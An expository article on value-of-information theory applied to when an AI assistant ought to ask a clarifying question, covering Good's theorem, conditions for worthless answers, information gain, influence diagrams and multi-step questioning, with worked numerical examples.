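# When Asking a Question Is Worth Nothing, or Almost Nothing

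## How the value of an answer is calculated

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by choosing after they learn something than by choosing straight away. Statisticians and economists developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s for people deciding whether to pay for a survey or a test before making a decision. Builders of AI assistants have since applied it to a smaller and far more frequent decision, which is whether to act on a best guess or ask the user when a request is ambiguous. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, and Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, both built language-model agents that decide whether to ask by calculating the value of the answer.

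An answer that would not change a choice is worth nothing to that choice. An answer that would change it only in an unlikely case can be worth too little to justify the interruption. Stating exactly when each of these is true requires a few definitions.

### Actions, hypotheses and beliefs

The agent, which may be a person or a program, must choose one action from a set without knowing what the person it works for wants. A *value hypothesis* is one possible account of what that person wants. It gives every action a *utility*, a number for how good the result would be for that person. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so an 8 is meaningful only in comparison with other utilities, such as a 10 and a −90. Anyone weighing the benefit of a question against the burden of asking it must therefore express both on the same scale.

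The agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to the hypotheses. This belief is called the prior before an answer and the posterior after it. The probabilities are one agent's degrees of confidence, and they can be very inaccurate.

To score an action, take its utility under each hypothesis, multiply by the probability of that hypothesis, and add up. The result is the action's expected utility. Writing b for the belief, θ for a hypothesis and a for an action:

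EU(a, b) = Σ b(θ) · U(a, θ), summed over all θ

An agent that has to act now does best to take the action with the highest score. That highest score is the value of choosing under belief b:

V(b) = the maximum of EU(a, b) over all actions a

Now suppose the agent can put a question first. Each possible answer would lead to some posterior b′, and under that posterior the agent would again pick whatever scores highest, which is worth V(b′). The agent has not heard the answer yet, so it weights each V(b′) by the probability of the answer that leads there. The value of information is the difference this makes:

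Value of information = E[V(b′)] − V(b)

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, define the value this way for economic decisions in general, and Dong and colleagues use the same formula with hypotheses about what a user intends. The formula does not include the cost of asking. Subtracting that cost gives the *net value of asking*, and Dong and colleagues' agent asks a question only when the net value is above zero.

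The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. Someone who decides using an ordinary forecast has an expected utility of 77. If they could know the weather for certain before deciding, their expected utility would be 91. Certainty is therefore worth 14 to them, and they should pay no more than that for any forecast.

### Delete or archive

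An assistant tidying a disk finds a folder of duplicate files, which it can delete or archive. Archiving is worth 8 whatever the user wants, since the files are out of the way but still take up some space. Deleting is worth 10 if the user wants the files gone and −90 if the user needs some of them.

The *dissenting weight*, ε, is the total probability of the hypotheses under which the action that the rest favour is not the best one. Here it is the probability that the user needs some of the files. Deleting has an expected utility of 10(1 − ε) − 90ε = 10 − 100ε, while archiving stays at 8. The two are equal at the *switching point*, ε = 2%. The assistant should delete below that point and archive above it. So an assistant that is 95% sure the user wants the files gone should still archive them, because deleting would do so much damage in the remaining 5% of cases.

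Each action's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against a probability like ε, and switching points are places where two lines cross. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, give the general formula. If action i is worth uᵢ + p·dᵢ at probability p, then actions i and j tie at

p = (uᵢ − uⱼ) / (dⱼ − dᵢ)

For the folder this is (10 − 8) / (0 + 100), or 2% again. With three or more actions, a crossing between two lines matters only if it lies on the upper envelope, which is the highest line at each value of p. De Lara and Gossner use three actions worth 3(1 − p), 2 and 5p/2. The best choice changes at p = 1/3 and again at p = 4/5. The lines for 3(1 − p) and 5p/2 also cross at about p = 0.55, but both actions are worth only about 1.36 there and the constant one is worth 2, so an agent would take neither.

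Suppose next that the assistant can ask, "Do you need anything in this folder?", and get a *perfect answer*, one that reveals the true hypothesis with certainty. With probability 1 − ε, the assistant learns that it can safely delete the folder, for a utility of 10. With probability ε, it learns that it should archive the folder, for a utility of 8. Its expected utility with the answer is therefore 10 − 2ε, and the value of the answer is this amount minus the highest expected utility it could get without asking.

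| ε | Best action now | Expected utility now | Expected utility after a perfect answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Archive | 8 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| 2% | Either | 8 | 9.96 | 1.96 |
| 1% | Delete | 9 | 9.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | Delete | 9.9 | 9.998 | 0.098 |

The value of an answer is calculated differently on each side of the switching point. At 5% doubt, the assistant would have archived without asking, and there is a 95% chance that the reply will allow it to delete instead, for a gain of 2. At 1% doubt, it would have deleted, and the reply will almost certainly tell it to go ahead. The answer then has value only in the one case in a hundred where it prevents a wrong deletion, which changes the payoff from −90 to 8, a gain of 98. Below the switching point, the value is therefore 98ε, where ε is the doubt, so it shrinks in proportion to the doubt and is zero only when there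 is no doubt.

Most questions leave more uncertainty than this one. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user has opened the folder this month, and 80% of users who need the files would say yes, compared with 10% of those who don't. If ε starts at 5%, the chance of a yes is 4% plus 9.5%, or 13.5%. Bayes' rule reweights each hypothesis by how likely the answer is if that hypothesis is true. A yes raises ε to about 30% (4 parts in 13.5), so the assistant archives for 8. A no lowers ε to about 1.2%, which is below the switching point, so the assistant deletes for an expected 8.84. The average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 8.73, so the question is worth 0.73.

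That is well below 1.9, the value of a perfect answer. No answer about the same hypotheses can be worth more than a perfect one, whose value is often quick to compute. At ε = 0.1%, an assistant can rule out every question about the folder that costs more than 0.098 without evaluating each one.

### Why a free answer never has negative value

None of the values so far has been below zero, and none could be for an agent that maximises expected utility, because such an agent can always ignore what it hears.

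Let a₀ be the best action under the present belief b. Whatever the answer, a₀ is still available afterwards, so V(b′) is at least EU(a₀, b′). Now average both sides over the possible answers. An action's expected utility is linear in the belief, and posteriors reached by Bayes' rule average out to the prior (the 30% and the 1.2% above, weighted by 13.5% and 86.5%, give back 5%). The average of EU(a₀, b′) is therefore EU(a₀, b), which is V(b). Hence

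E[V(b′)] ≥ V(b)

and the value of information is zero or more.

The same proof has a geometric form. V is the highest of a set of straight lines, so it is convex, which means that a chord between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, and the theorem follows in one step. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove it this way for their assistant, and the philosopher Skyrms draws it in *The Value of Knowledge*. For the folder, the graph of V starts at 10 where ε is zero, falls to 8 at the switching point and stays flat from there. A perfect answer moves the belief to one end of the graph or the other, so its expected result lies on the chord from 10 at the left end to 8 at the right. The value of the answer is the vertical gap between the chord and the graph, which is widest at the switching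 point, where it is 1.96. De Lara and Gossner find more generally that information is most valuable when it breaks a tie between actions.

*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, illustrates the algebra with an analogy. A government wants to maximise total net income and must pick one tax regime for the whole United States. If it could instead pick the best regime for each state, the total could not fall, because every state would do at least as well as under any uniform regime. The possible answers to a question correspond to the states, and an agent that asks first can choose its action separately for each answer.

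AI researchers usually credit this concept to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. Philosophers name the theorem after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page note on it in 1967. Good was replying to a puzzle from A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. The probability that the horse wins, given only that the champion jockey is riding, is correct relative to that evidence, and so is the probability given everything else known about the race, so it is unclear why a bettor should prefer the second. Good showed that choices made on more evidence have at least as high an expected utility, provided the evidence is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the earlier history of the argument. Good acknowledged Raiffa and Schlaifer's treatment. L. J. Savage had proved a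 version in 1954, Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had left an analogous proof in two manuscript pages that Skyrms came across decades later.

### What the theorem assumes

"Free" has to be read strictly. Ahmed and Salow take it to mean requiring no money, no time and no missed opportunity, and few questions to a busy user are free in that sense.

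The agent must also update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action under its new belief, and it must expect to do so when deciding whether to ask. Skyrms describes two people who don't meet these conditions. One is a prisoner who firmly believes that his captor is about to implant a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. The other is a compulsive loser, who learns correctly and then picks the worst action available. Either may have good reason to stay ignorant. A more common problem is probably that an agent will do the same thing whatever it hears. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that more information brings such an agent no benefit.

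The calculation assumes that asking doesn't change the options or their payoffs. In Skyrms's example, taken from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is, so it can't be used later. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by Schwarz, describes a reader choosing between two books, one of them a crime novel whose plot summary reveals the villain. Reading the summary is free and informative, but it spoils the novel. In the folder example, the assumption would fail if the disk filled up before the reply came and archiving became impossible.

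Agents built on language models do not survey every possible action. They draft a few candidates and take the best, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues work out how much of the guarantee still holds for such agents. Suppose each draft independently misses the best action with probability at most δ, and payoffs span a range D. Then K drafts all miss with probability at most δ to the power K, and the expected shortfall is at most D times that (they add a tolerance for near misses, left out here). Payoffs for the folder run from −90 to 10, so D is 100. If δ is 10%, the expected shortfall for an agent that drafts a single action could be as much as 10, which is more than the 1.9 that a perfect answer is worth at ε = 5%. With two drafts the shortfall is at most 1, and asking is again sure to beat even a flawless choice made now. At ε = 0.1%, where the answer is worth 0.098, the same assurance takes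 four drafts.

Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem does not cover every agent that someone might call rational. It fails under some rival accounts of expected utility and for some kinds of inexact observation.

It is also a claim about expectations, which the agent calculates from its own probabilities. Ahmed and Salow note that a free tip on a horse may mislead, and that listening to it is better only given what the bettor believed beforehand. Those beliefs can be wrong, and the calculation won't reveal it. Suppose an assistant puts ε at 0.1% when the true rate among users like this one is 5%. It values a perfect answer at 0.098 and, if asking would reduce the payoff by more than that, deletes the folder without asking. At the true rate, deleting without asking is worth 5 and asking first is worth 9.9, so the answer is worth 4.9, fifty times what the assistant calculated.

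## The exact condition for a worthless answer

The value of information is never negative, and it is zero if and only if some action that is best now would remain best after every answer that has a positive probability. An agent in that position can take the action without asking.

To prove this, let a₀ be any action that is best under the present belief b. Posteriors average out to the prior, so the expected utility of a₀, averaged over the possible answers, is V(b). Putting that average in place of V(b) in the definition gives

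Value of information = Σ P(answer) · [V(b′) − EU(a₀, b′)], summed over all answers

The bracket is the amount by which the expected utility of the best action after an answer exceeds that of a₀. It can't be negative, since V(b′) is the highest expected utility available. If a₀ remains best after every possible answer, every bracket is zero and so is the sum. If another action is better than a₀ after even one answer with positive probability, that bracket is positive and no other bracket can offset it, so the answer has value.

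The assistant that must delete or archive a folder can ask whether the user has opened it this month. At ε = 5% the question was worth 0.73, because a "no" lowered ε below 2%, the point where the assistant switches from archiving to deleting. At ε = 10%, a "yes" raises ε to about 47% and a "no" lowers it to about 2.4%. Both are above 2%, so the assistant archives the folder either way and the question is worth nothing. The question has value only if ε starts between about 0.25% and 8.4%, because only then can an answer move it across the switching point. A perfect answer would still be worth 1.8 at ε = 10%, so this question is worthless there only because its answers aren't informative enough.

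When several actions tie for best before the question is asked, if one stays best after every answer, they all do. The condition therefore doesn't depend on which one the assistant happens to favour. For example, deleting and archiving are equally good at ε = 2%. If archiving stayed best after every answer but deleting did not, archiving would be at least as good as deleting after every answer and strictly better after at least one. It would then be strictly better on average, so the two could not have tied. De Lara and Gossner prove this equivalence as part of their Proposition 2.

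Ties are also why "would the answer change what the agent does?" is not quite the right test. If two backup drives are equally good whatever the user wants, and the assistant uses one after a yes and the other after a no, the answer changes the action but has zero value.

The same condition applies to an agent that already has some evidence and could get more. According to *Revelation Control* (2026), the extra evidence is worthless exactly when some rule for choosing that uses only the old evidence would still be optimal.

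### How far a belief can move before it matters

De Lara and Gossner define a *confidence set*, which contains every belief at which all the actions that are best now would still be best. Under their condition, information has zero value if and only if the posterior is certain to be in this set.

In their example with three actions, with payoffs (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 5/2) in states 1 and 2, the middle action is best while the probability of state 2 lies between 1/3 and 4/5. For an agent that starts at 1/2, that interval is the confidence set. Evidence that will move the agent to either 0.4 or 0.6 is informative but worthless. Evidence that will move it to 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, is worth 0.2, because at 0.2 the first action yields 2.4 and the middle one only 2. If the agent starts exactly at 1/3, two actions tie, so the confidence set shrinks to a single point and any evidence that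 moves the belief has some value.

De Lara and Gossner also prove two bounds that turn this yes-or-no test into a rough estimate. The value of information is at most a constant times the expected distance between the posterior and the confidence set, so an answer is worth little if it seldom moves the belief out of the set or moves it only just outside. The value is at least another constant times the probability that the posterior lands outside the set by some chosen margin, so an answer must be worth something if it has a fair chance of moving the belief well outside.

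For the three actions above, the gain is exactly 3 times the amount by which the posterior falls below 1/3, or 2.5 times the amount by which it rises above 4/5. The constants are generally harder to find because they depend on payoffs across the whole problem, not only those near the current belief.

### Known answers, irrelevant answers and agreement on the action

A question can be worthless because the agent already knows the answer. If the agent is certain that the user will say yes, hearing a yes doesn't change any of its probabilities. The question then has zero value for any decision the agent might face, however large the stakes.

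An answer can also tell the asker something new that makes no difference to the choice. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has four moves, walls block some routes, and it can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple or some corn. Only two routes could turn out to be best. The robot would collect the cherry on both routes and the pear on neither, so rating those two foods wouldn't help it choose. It needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

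*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has a similar case, in which an agent learns what a person wants by requesting demonstrations on a grid. Every route from the squares on the right-hand side crosses a certain type of terrain. More demonstrations from those squares would be useless, because the agent couldn't avoid the terrain even if it learned how much the person disliked it.

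The remaining possibility is the easiest to overlook. The value hypotheses may disagree about what the person is trying to achieve and still rank the same action first. Suppose an assistant is booking a trip for someone who might care most about cost, about emissions or about arriving rested:

| Action | Spend as little as possible | Emit as little as possible | Arrive rested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 8 | 9 | 7 |
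| Plane | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Coach | 7 | 7 | 1 |

The traveller who wants to arrive rested would much prefer the plane to the coach, and the other two would prefer the coach. But the train comes first in every column, so it has the highest expected utility under any belief about the three hypotheses, and asking which one is true is worth nothing.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) points out that one can often transform a reward function (a numerical score for behaviour) without changing the best policy or the ranking of any two courses of action. A person's choices among those courses of action can't reveal which version they hold, and nobody needs to know which it is to make such choices.

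It matters which of these an agent is dealing with, because different events would make the question worth asking. If the train sells out, the assistant must choose between the plane and the coach. With the three hypotheses equally likely, the coach is the better guess, with an expected utility of 5. A perfect answer would raise that to about 6.67, so the question becomes worth about 1.67. If the robot gets a fifth move, a route that skips the cherry might become worth considering. But if an agent already knows the answer, a change in its options won't make the question worth asking.

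### Information gain is a different quantity

Many systems choose their questions by *expected information gain*, which is how much an answer is expected to change the agent's beliefs. This is usually calculated as the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. Learning how a fair coin landed provides one bit.

If the three travel hypotheses are equally likely, a perfect answer provides log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is the most information possible about three possibilities. But the assistant books the train whatever the answer is. An agent that chose questions by information gain alone would still ask this one first.

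*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that the mismatch between how much information an answer provides and how much it is worth can be arbitrarily large. In its construction, an agent has to guess the result of a fair coin toss and whether an unrelated rare event occurred. Suppose the event has a probability of 1%, and the penalty for a wrong guess is 1 for the event and 0.001 for the coin. Learning the coin's result provides one bit of information and is worth 0.0005, since a blind guess would be wrong half the time. Learning whether the event occurred provides only about 0.08 bits but is worth 0.01. The coin question therefore provides about twelve times as much information but has a twentieth of the value, and reducing the coin penalty further would widen the gap without limit.

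Tuisov shows that information gain and value are equal for one type of task, in which the agent announces a probability for each possibility and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. A forecaster scored this way should revise the forecast after any change in belief, however slight, so an answer is worthless only if it changes no beliefs. Most decisions, such as whether to board a train, don't allow such small adjustments.

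A small information gain does at least limit the value. If the wrong action can never lose more than M compared with the right one, Tuisov's bound is

Value of information ≤ M · √(I / 2)

where I is the expected information gain in nats (a bit is about 0.69 nats). For the folder, the worst mistake is to delete files that the user needs, which loses 98. At ε = 0.1%, a perfect answer provides about 0.0079 nats, so the bound is about 6.2. The true value is 0.098, more than sixty times lower. The bound is correct, but an assistant that relied on it would ask far too often.

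Lindner and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring information about a narrower target. Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning, takes the policies that might be best and picks the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. The agent then asks the question that is most informative about that difference. In simulated tasks, including driving and robot control, the method performed as well as earlier methods or better with significantly fewer questions. The researchers had also considered targeting the identity of the best policy, but this is hard to compute and could lead an agent to use questions to distinguish two policies that are worth nearly the same.

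### Why exact zeros need discrete choices

When an agent has only a few actions to choose from, questions worth exactly nothing are common. Any action that is strictly better than the others at some belief is best across a whole region of beliefs around it, so an agent whose beliefs lie inside that region can learn a fair amount without its best action changing.

An action that varies continuously usually has no such slack. Suppose an assistant sets the brightness of a screen anywhere from 0 to 1. The user wants either 0 or 1, and the utility is minus the square of the error. The best setting is then p, the probability that the user wants 1, so it changes whenever p does. If an answer will shift p up or down by δ, with equal chances, it is worth exactly δ². A shift of 0.1 is worth 0.01, and a shift of 0.01 is worth 0.0001.

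The square appears because a smaller shift in belief calls for a smaller adjustment to the screen, and each bit of adjustment also brings less benefit, since the old setting was already close to the best one. So an informative answer about a continuous choice is rarely worth exactly nothing, but its value falls so fast as the shift shrinks that an answer producing only a small shift is almost never worth the time or money spent asking.

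De Lara and Gossner give an example about insurance in which all of this can happen to the same person. The owner of some property can buy any amount of cover, at a fixed fee plus a price proportional to the cover. Below a certain probability of loss (about 0.334 with the numbers they use for illustration) the best choice is to buy none. Now the owner can get a little news, which will move that probability slightly up or slightly down with equal chances:

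| Owner's current position | Value of a small piece of news |
|---|---|
| Below the threshold, buying no cover | Exactly zero |
| At the threshold, undecided | Proportional to the shift in belief |
| Above the threshold, choosing how much to buy | Proportional to the square of the shift |

If the shift is half as large, the news is worth half as much to the undecided owner and a quarter as much to the owner who is already buying. The top row also shows that news can be worth exactly nothing even with a continuous range of options. The fixed fee makes small amounts of cover a bad deal, so the owner still buys none after slightly worse news.

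A small amount of information can also be a small chance of a large shift in belief. De Lara and Gossner consider an agent that watches briefly for a rare event. The agent will probably see nothing, and its belief will barely move. But if seeing the event would move the belief out of the confidence set, the value of watching is roughly proportional to the chance of seeing it, even for an agent well inside the set. A perfect answer about the folder works this way when ε is small.

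### Changing the options

Whether an answer is worthless depends on the available actions as well as on beliefs. The trip example changes if a shared car is also available, with a utility of 10 for the traveller who wants to save money, 6 for the one who wants to cut emissions and 2 for the one who wants to arrive rested. If the three are equally likely, the train is still the best guess, with an expected utility of 8 against 6 for the car. But with a perfect answer, the assistant would now choose the car for the traveller who wants to save money, which raises the expected utility to about 8.67. The question was worth nothing before the car was added and is now worth 0.67, although the user's wishes and the assistant's beliefs are the same.

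But more options don't always make answers more valuable. Whitmeyer (2026) shows when they do in *Making Information More Valuable*. Adding one new action that is best at some beliefs never lowers the value of any information, whatever the agent initially believes, if and only if a single existing action was previously best at all of those beliefs. Whitmeyer calls such an action "refining."

In the paper's example, a doctor sees an injured hand that may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. The doctor can put on a cast or do nothing. Suppose an insurer starts to cover surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident that the bone is out of place. Surgery replaces the cast as the best choice for some of the doctor's beliefs but never replaces doing nothing, so it can only make a diagnosis more valuable.

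Suppose the insurer covers stretching exercises instead. These are better than nothing for a break but worse than rest for a sprain, and they are the best choice when the doctor is unsure. They are now the best choice in part of the cast's region and part of the region for doing nothing. Even weak evidence would have helped a doctor who was torn between those two, but now it is useless because exercises will be the best choice whatever it shows.

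The action with payoffs (2, 2) in De Lara and Gossner's example has the same effect. It is a safe compromise, and such actions often make a question unnecessary. For an agent that gives the two states equal probability, a perfect answer would be worth 1.25 without this action. With it, a perfect answer is worth 0.75, and weak evidence is worth nothing.

Removing options rarely makes information more valuable in every case. Whitmeyer proves that it can do so only if the removed options were never needed, in which case nothing changes, or if every option that was ever the clear favourite is removed. The sold-out train is an example of the second case, since the train was the only option worth choosing, whatever one believed. Raising the stakes evenly doesn't make a worthless question valuable. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 multiplies the value of every answer by 1,000, which leaves a value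 of zero unchanged.

De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, finds that every change to a decision problem that makes all information at least as valuable as before is equivalent to adding a second, independent decision and summing the two payoffs. Suppose the assistant also has to choose a hotel, and the thrifty traveller would want a different one from the traveller who needs rest. Asking about priorities could then be worthwhile even though everyone should take the train. An assistant that evaluates a question only by its effect on the current decision will miss this value.

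### Finding a zero without any numbers

All of these calculations require utilities and probabilities, but sometimes a drawing of what depends on what is enough. An *influence diagram* has nodes for uncertain facts, decisions and utilities, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent observes the fact before it decides.

In *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, Poh and Horvitz (1996) prove that a fact is worthless to a decision if, once the decision is fixed, the fact carries no information about the utility. Learning the fact then doesn't change any action's expected utility, so the same action is best whatever the fact turns out to be.

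An analyst can check this by tracing paths through the diagram, using a rule called d-separation. Most nodes on a path block it if the agent already knows their values. The exception is a common effect, a node where two arrows on the path meet, which blocks the path unless the agent has observed it or something downstream of it. If every path between two nodes is blocked, neither node carries information about the other.

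In the folder example, the user's need for the files affects both the utility and whether the user has opened the folder this month. The colour of the desktop background has no path to the utility, so the assistant can rule out asking about it without estimating anything.

Poh and Horvitz also show how to rank some facts that do have value. They prove that if every path from one fact to the utility runs through a second fact, perfect information about the second is worth at least as much as perfect information about the first. For example, the only path from "opened this month" to the utility runs through "needs the files". At ε = 5%, "needs the files" is worth 1.9 and "opened this month" is worth 0.73, but the ranking would hold for any figures. The method often leaves some pairs of facts unranked, and these can be compared only by calculating their values.

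van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, study a test for agents that make several decisions. It allows for several utility nodes, whose values add up, and it counts only the ones that a decision can affect. This is how an analyst could dismiss the question about the cherry. If the robot will collect the cherry on either route, the enjoyment of it can have a utility node of its own, with no arrow leading there from the choice of route.

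We apply the test to each observation that feeds into a decision. If the observation carries no information about the utilities that the decision can affect, given the decision itself and everything else the agent observes when making it, we delete the arrow from the observation to the decision. One deletion can make others possible, so we repeat the test until no more arrows can be deleted. The order of the deletions does not affect the final diagram.

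The repetition matters when deleting one arrow makes another unnecessary. Suppose one program chooses how to compress a folder, and a second program sees that choice and decides where to store the folder. The second program also reads a log entry that has no bearing on the result, and the first program sees a draft of that entry. At first the draft seems relevant to the first program, because it helps predict what the second program will read and so perhaps what it will do. Once the analyst deletes the arrow from the log entry to the second program, the draft is no longer connected to anything that matters, so the arrow from the draft to the first program can go too.

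Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this test in 2000 and proved it sound, which means that if the test deletes an observation's arrow, the observation has zero value in every model with that diagram. Van Merwijk and colleagues later proved it complete, meaning that if the arrow survives, some choice of probabilities and utilities gives the observation positive value. So no sound test that uses only the diagram could delete more arrows.

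An observation can be worthless even if its arrow survives. In the simplest diagram, an agent sees a fact and then acts, and both the fact and the action affect the utility. If the fact is a coin toss and the agent earns 1 for matching it, seeing the coin is worth 0.5. If the fact is the traveller's priority and the utilities are those in the travel table, seeing it is worth nothing. The diagram is the same in both cases, and the arrow survives in both. The agent can therefore conclude that an observation is worthless if its arrow is deleted, but has to calculate the value if the arrow survives.

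Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the test to a model in which a person suggests actions to an AI system, which then decides what to do. The arrow from each suggestion to the system's next decision remains after the test, so the suggestions can be valuable as evidence about the system's reward. Whether they are valuable in a given case depends on what the system already believes and what else it could do.

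The completeness proof has two restrictions. First, it covers observations of facts in the environment, but not an agent's memory of its own past decisions. An agent can often settle on its first action in advance, so it doesn't need to check later what it did, even though the arrow survives the test. Second, the diagram must be *soluble*, meaning that the agent can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed in earlier ones. This always holds for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done, and it holds for some forgetful agents. For diagrams that are not soluble, *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves that some conditions of a proposed test are necessary, but leaves open whether the rest are.

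## Questions that are worthless now but useful later or together

An answer is worthless if the same action is best whatever the reply, provided the agent acts as soon as it hears the reply. If the agent can ask a second question or has several steps to take, it can correctly calculate that a question has zero value and still do worse by not asking it.

### Two answers that are useful only together

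Suppose an assistant is arranging transport from an airport for two colleagues, each of whom will land on either Monday or Tuesday. The taxi company needs to know today whether to expect one trip or two. The right taxi booking is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Bus tickets, valid on both days, are worth 6. The assistant thinks each colleague is equally likely to land on either day, regardless of when the other lands.

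Whether a taxi booking is right depends on whether the two arrival days match. Its expected utility is 5, which is less than that of the bus, so the assistant buys bus tickets. If it learns whether the first colleague lands on Monday or Tuesday, the chance of a match is still one half. The bus remains the best choice, so the answer is worth 0. The second colleague's answer is also worth 0 on its own. But an assistant that knows both days always makes the right booking, so the two answers together are worth 4.

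If each question subtracts 1 from the total, the assistant should ask both and end up with 8 instead of 6. An agent that looks only one question ahead asks neither, because it compares buying tickets now with asking one colleague and then buying tickets, and the second plan is worse by 1. If someone had told it the first colleague's arrival day, it would have valued the second question at 4 and asked it.

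A correct calculation includes what the agent can do after the reply. Let W(b) be the value of belief b to an agent that may go on asking, and let c be the cost of a question:

W(b) = the larger of V(b) and the maximum of E[W(b′)] − c over the remaining questions

An agent that looks one question ahead uses V(b′) where it should use W(b′). W is never less than V, so the agent can undervalue a question but can't overvalue it. If a question is worth asking on the one-step calculation, asking it is better than acting now, although another question might be a better place to start. Even if no question is worth asking on that calculation, the agent may still do better to ask one than to stop.

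The first question also gains value if the second answer is coming anyway. If the second colleague has promised to send an itinerary this afternoon, asking the first colleague is worth 4. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) makes the general point that the promise of free information can make a small amount of other information worth acquiring when it otherwise never would be.

Sometimes changing the question is enough. "Are you both landing on the same day?" is worth 4 by itself, so even an agent that looks only one question ahead would ask it, provided that the agent thinks of it and one of the colleagues knows the answer.

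### Weak answers that add up

Answers can also be too weak to matter on their own. The assistant with the folder of duplicate files started with a 10% doubt. Asking whether the user had opened the folder this month was worth nothing, because even a "no" would have left the doubt at 2.4%, just above the 2% switching point.

Suppose the assistant can ask several questions that are each as reliable as that one, such as whether the user has shared the folder recently, and that the answers are independent given whether the user needs the files. Two "no" answers then lower the probability that the user needs the files to about 0.55%, and the assistant deletes the folder.

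| Questions asked | Value of the answers | Average per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.44 | 0.36 |

Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, study this pattern for someone who has a fixed budget of measurements and wants to find the best of several alternatives. The value of measuring often follows an S-curve, which stays near zero for the first few measurements, then climbs, then levels off. So someone choosing among many indistinguishable alternatives can often do better by leaving some unmeasured and concentrating the budget on the rest.

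A rule that always picks the most valuable single measurement can do badly on an S-curve. Powell's guide to this research, *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, describes a remedy called KG(*), which looks for the number of measurements with the highest average value per measurement. That number is two for the folder.

Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that information doesn't always have diminishing returns. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) shows that whether it does depends partly on how the amount of information is measured. Returns always diminish under one natural measure, but almost never diminish over the whole range under another.

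### What it costs to look further ahead

An agent could avoid these errors by evaluating every possible plan, but the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of questions. Each yes/no question is either unasked, answered yes or answered no, so n questions allow 3ⁿ states of knowledge. Ten questions allow 59,049 states, and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. With twenty questions, an agent that looks one question ahead has only twenty values to calculate.

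The builders of early medical expert systems therefore looked only one test ahead, according to Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*. The researchers call this approach myopic and point out that it contradicts itself, because the system values each test as if it were the last and then considers another once the result is in. It was unclear how much this reduced accuracy in practice. The researchers knew of few studies, and in one of them, on congenital heart disease, looking one test ahead did not significantly reduce diagnostic accuracy.

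Even calculating the value of a given set of observations can be hard. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) proves that the calculation is #P-complete in one of the simplest models, where the observations are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. A fast, exact method for all such models would prove that P = NP. But the paper gives efficient algorithms for chains, in which each hidden fact depends directly only on the one before it.

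Heckerman and colleagues propose a shortcut. Their system first calculates the net value of each test alone and, if any is positive, performs the test with the highest. If none has a positive value, it ranks the tests by net value and evaluates the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its total cost, the system performs the top-ranked test and repeats the procedure with the result. With twenty tests, one round takes at most 39 calculations.

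To evaluate a large group of questions, the system uses *weights of evidence*. The weight of an answer is the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. The weights of independent answers add up. If the assistant starts with a 10% doubt, it needs a total weight of about −1.69 before it should delete the folder. One "no" has a weight of −1.50, just short of this threshold, so the assistant needs two, which total −3.01. For a long list of answers, the total roughly follows a bell curve, so the system can estimate the chance of crossing the threshold without listing every combination of replies.

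In its basic form, the method needs two hypotheses, two actions and answers that are independent given the hypothesis. The folder example meets these requirements, but the taxi booking does not. Each colleague's answer alone has zero weight as evidence about whether the days match, so adding the weights gives zero for the pair as well. Heckerman and colleagues can handle some dependent answers by merging them into a single variable, but someone must first notice that the answers belong together.

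Looking only one step ahead is also safe enough under some conditions. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, derive a performance bound for a one-step method when the value of information is *submodular*, which means that an observation never adds more after other observations than it would have added before them. The taxi questions violate this condition, since the second is worth 0 before the first answer and 4 after it.

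### Postponing a question

Some questions matter for a later step but not for the next one. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) describes a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who might want apple, blueberry or cherry. Alice is at the office and the robot can't reach her. All three pies need the same crust, so the robot makes it, waits for Alice to come home, asks her which filling she wants and finishes the pie.

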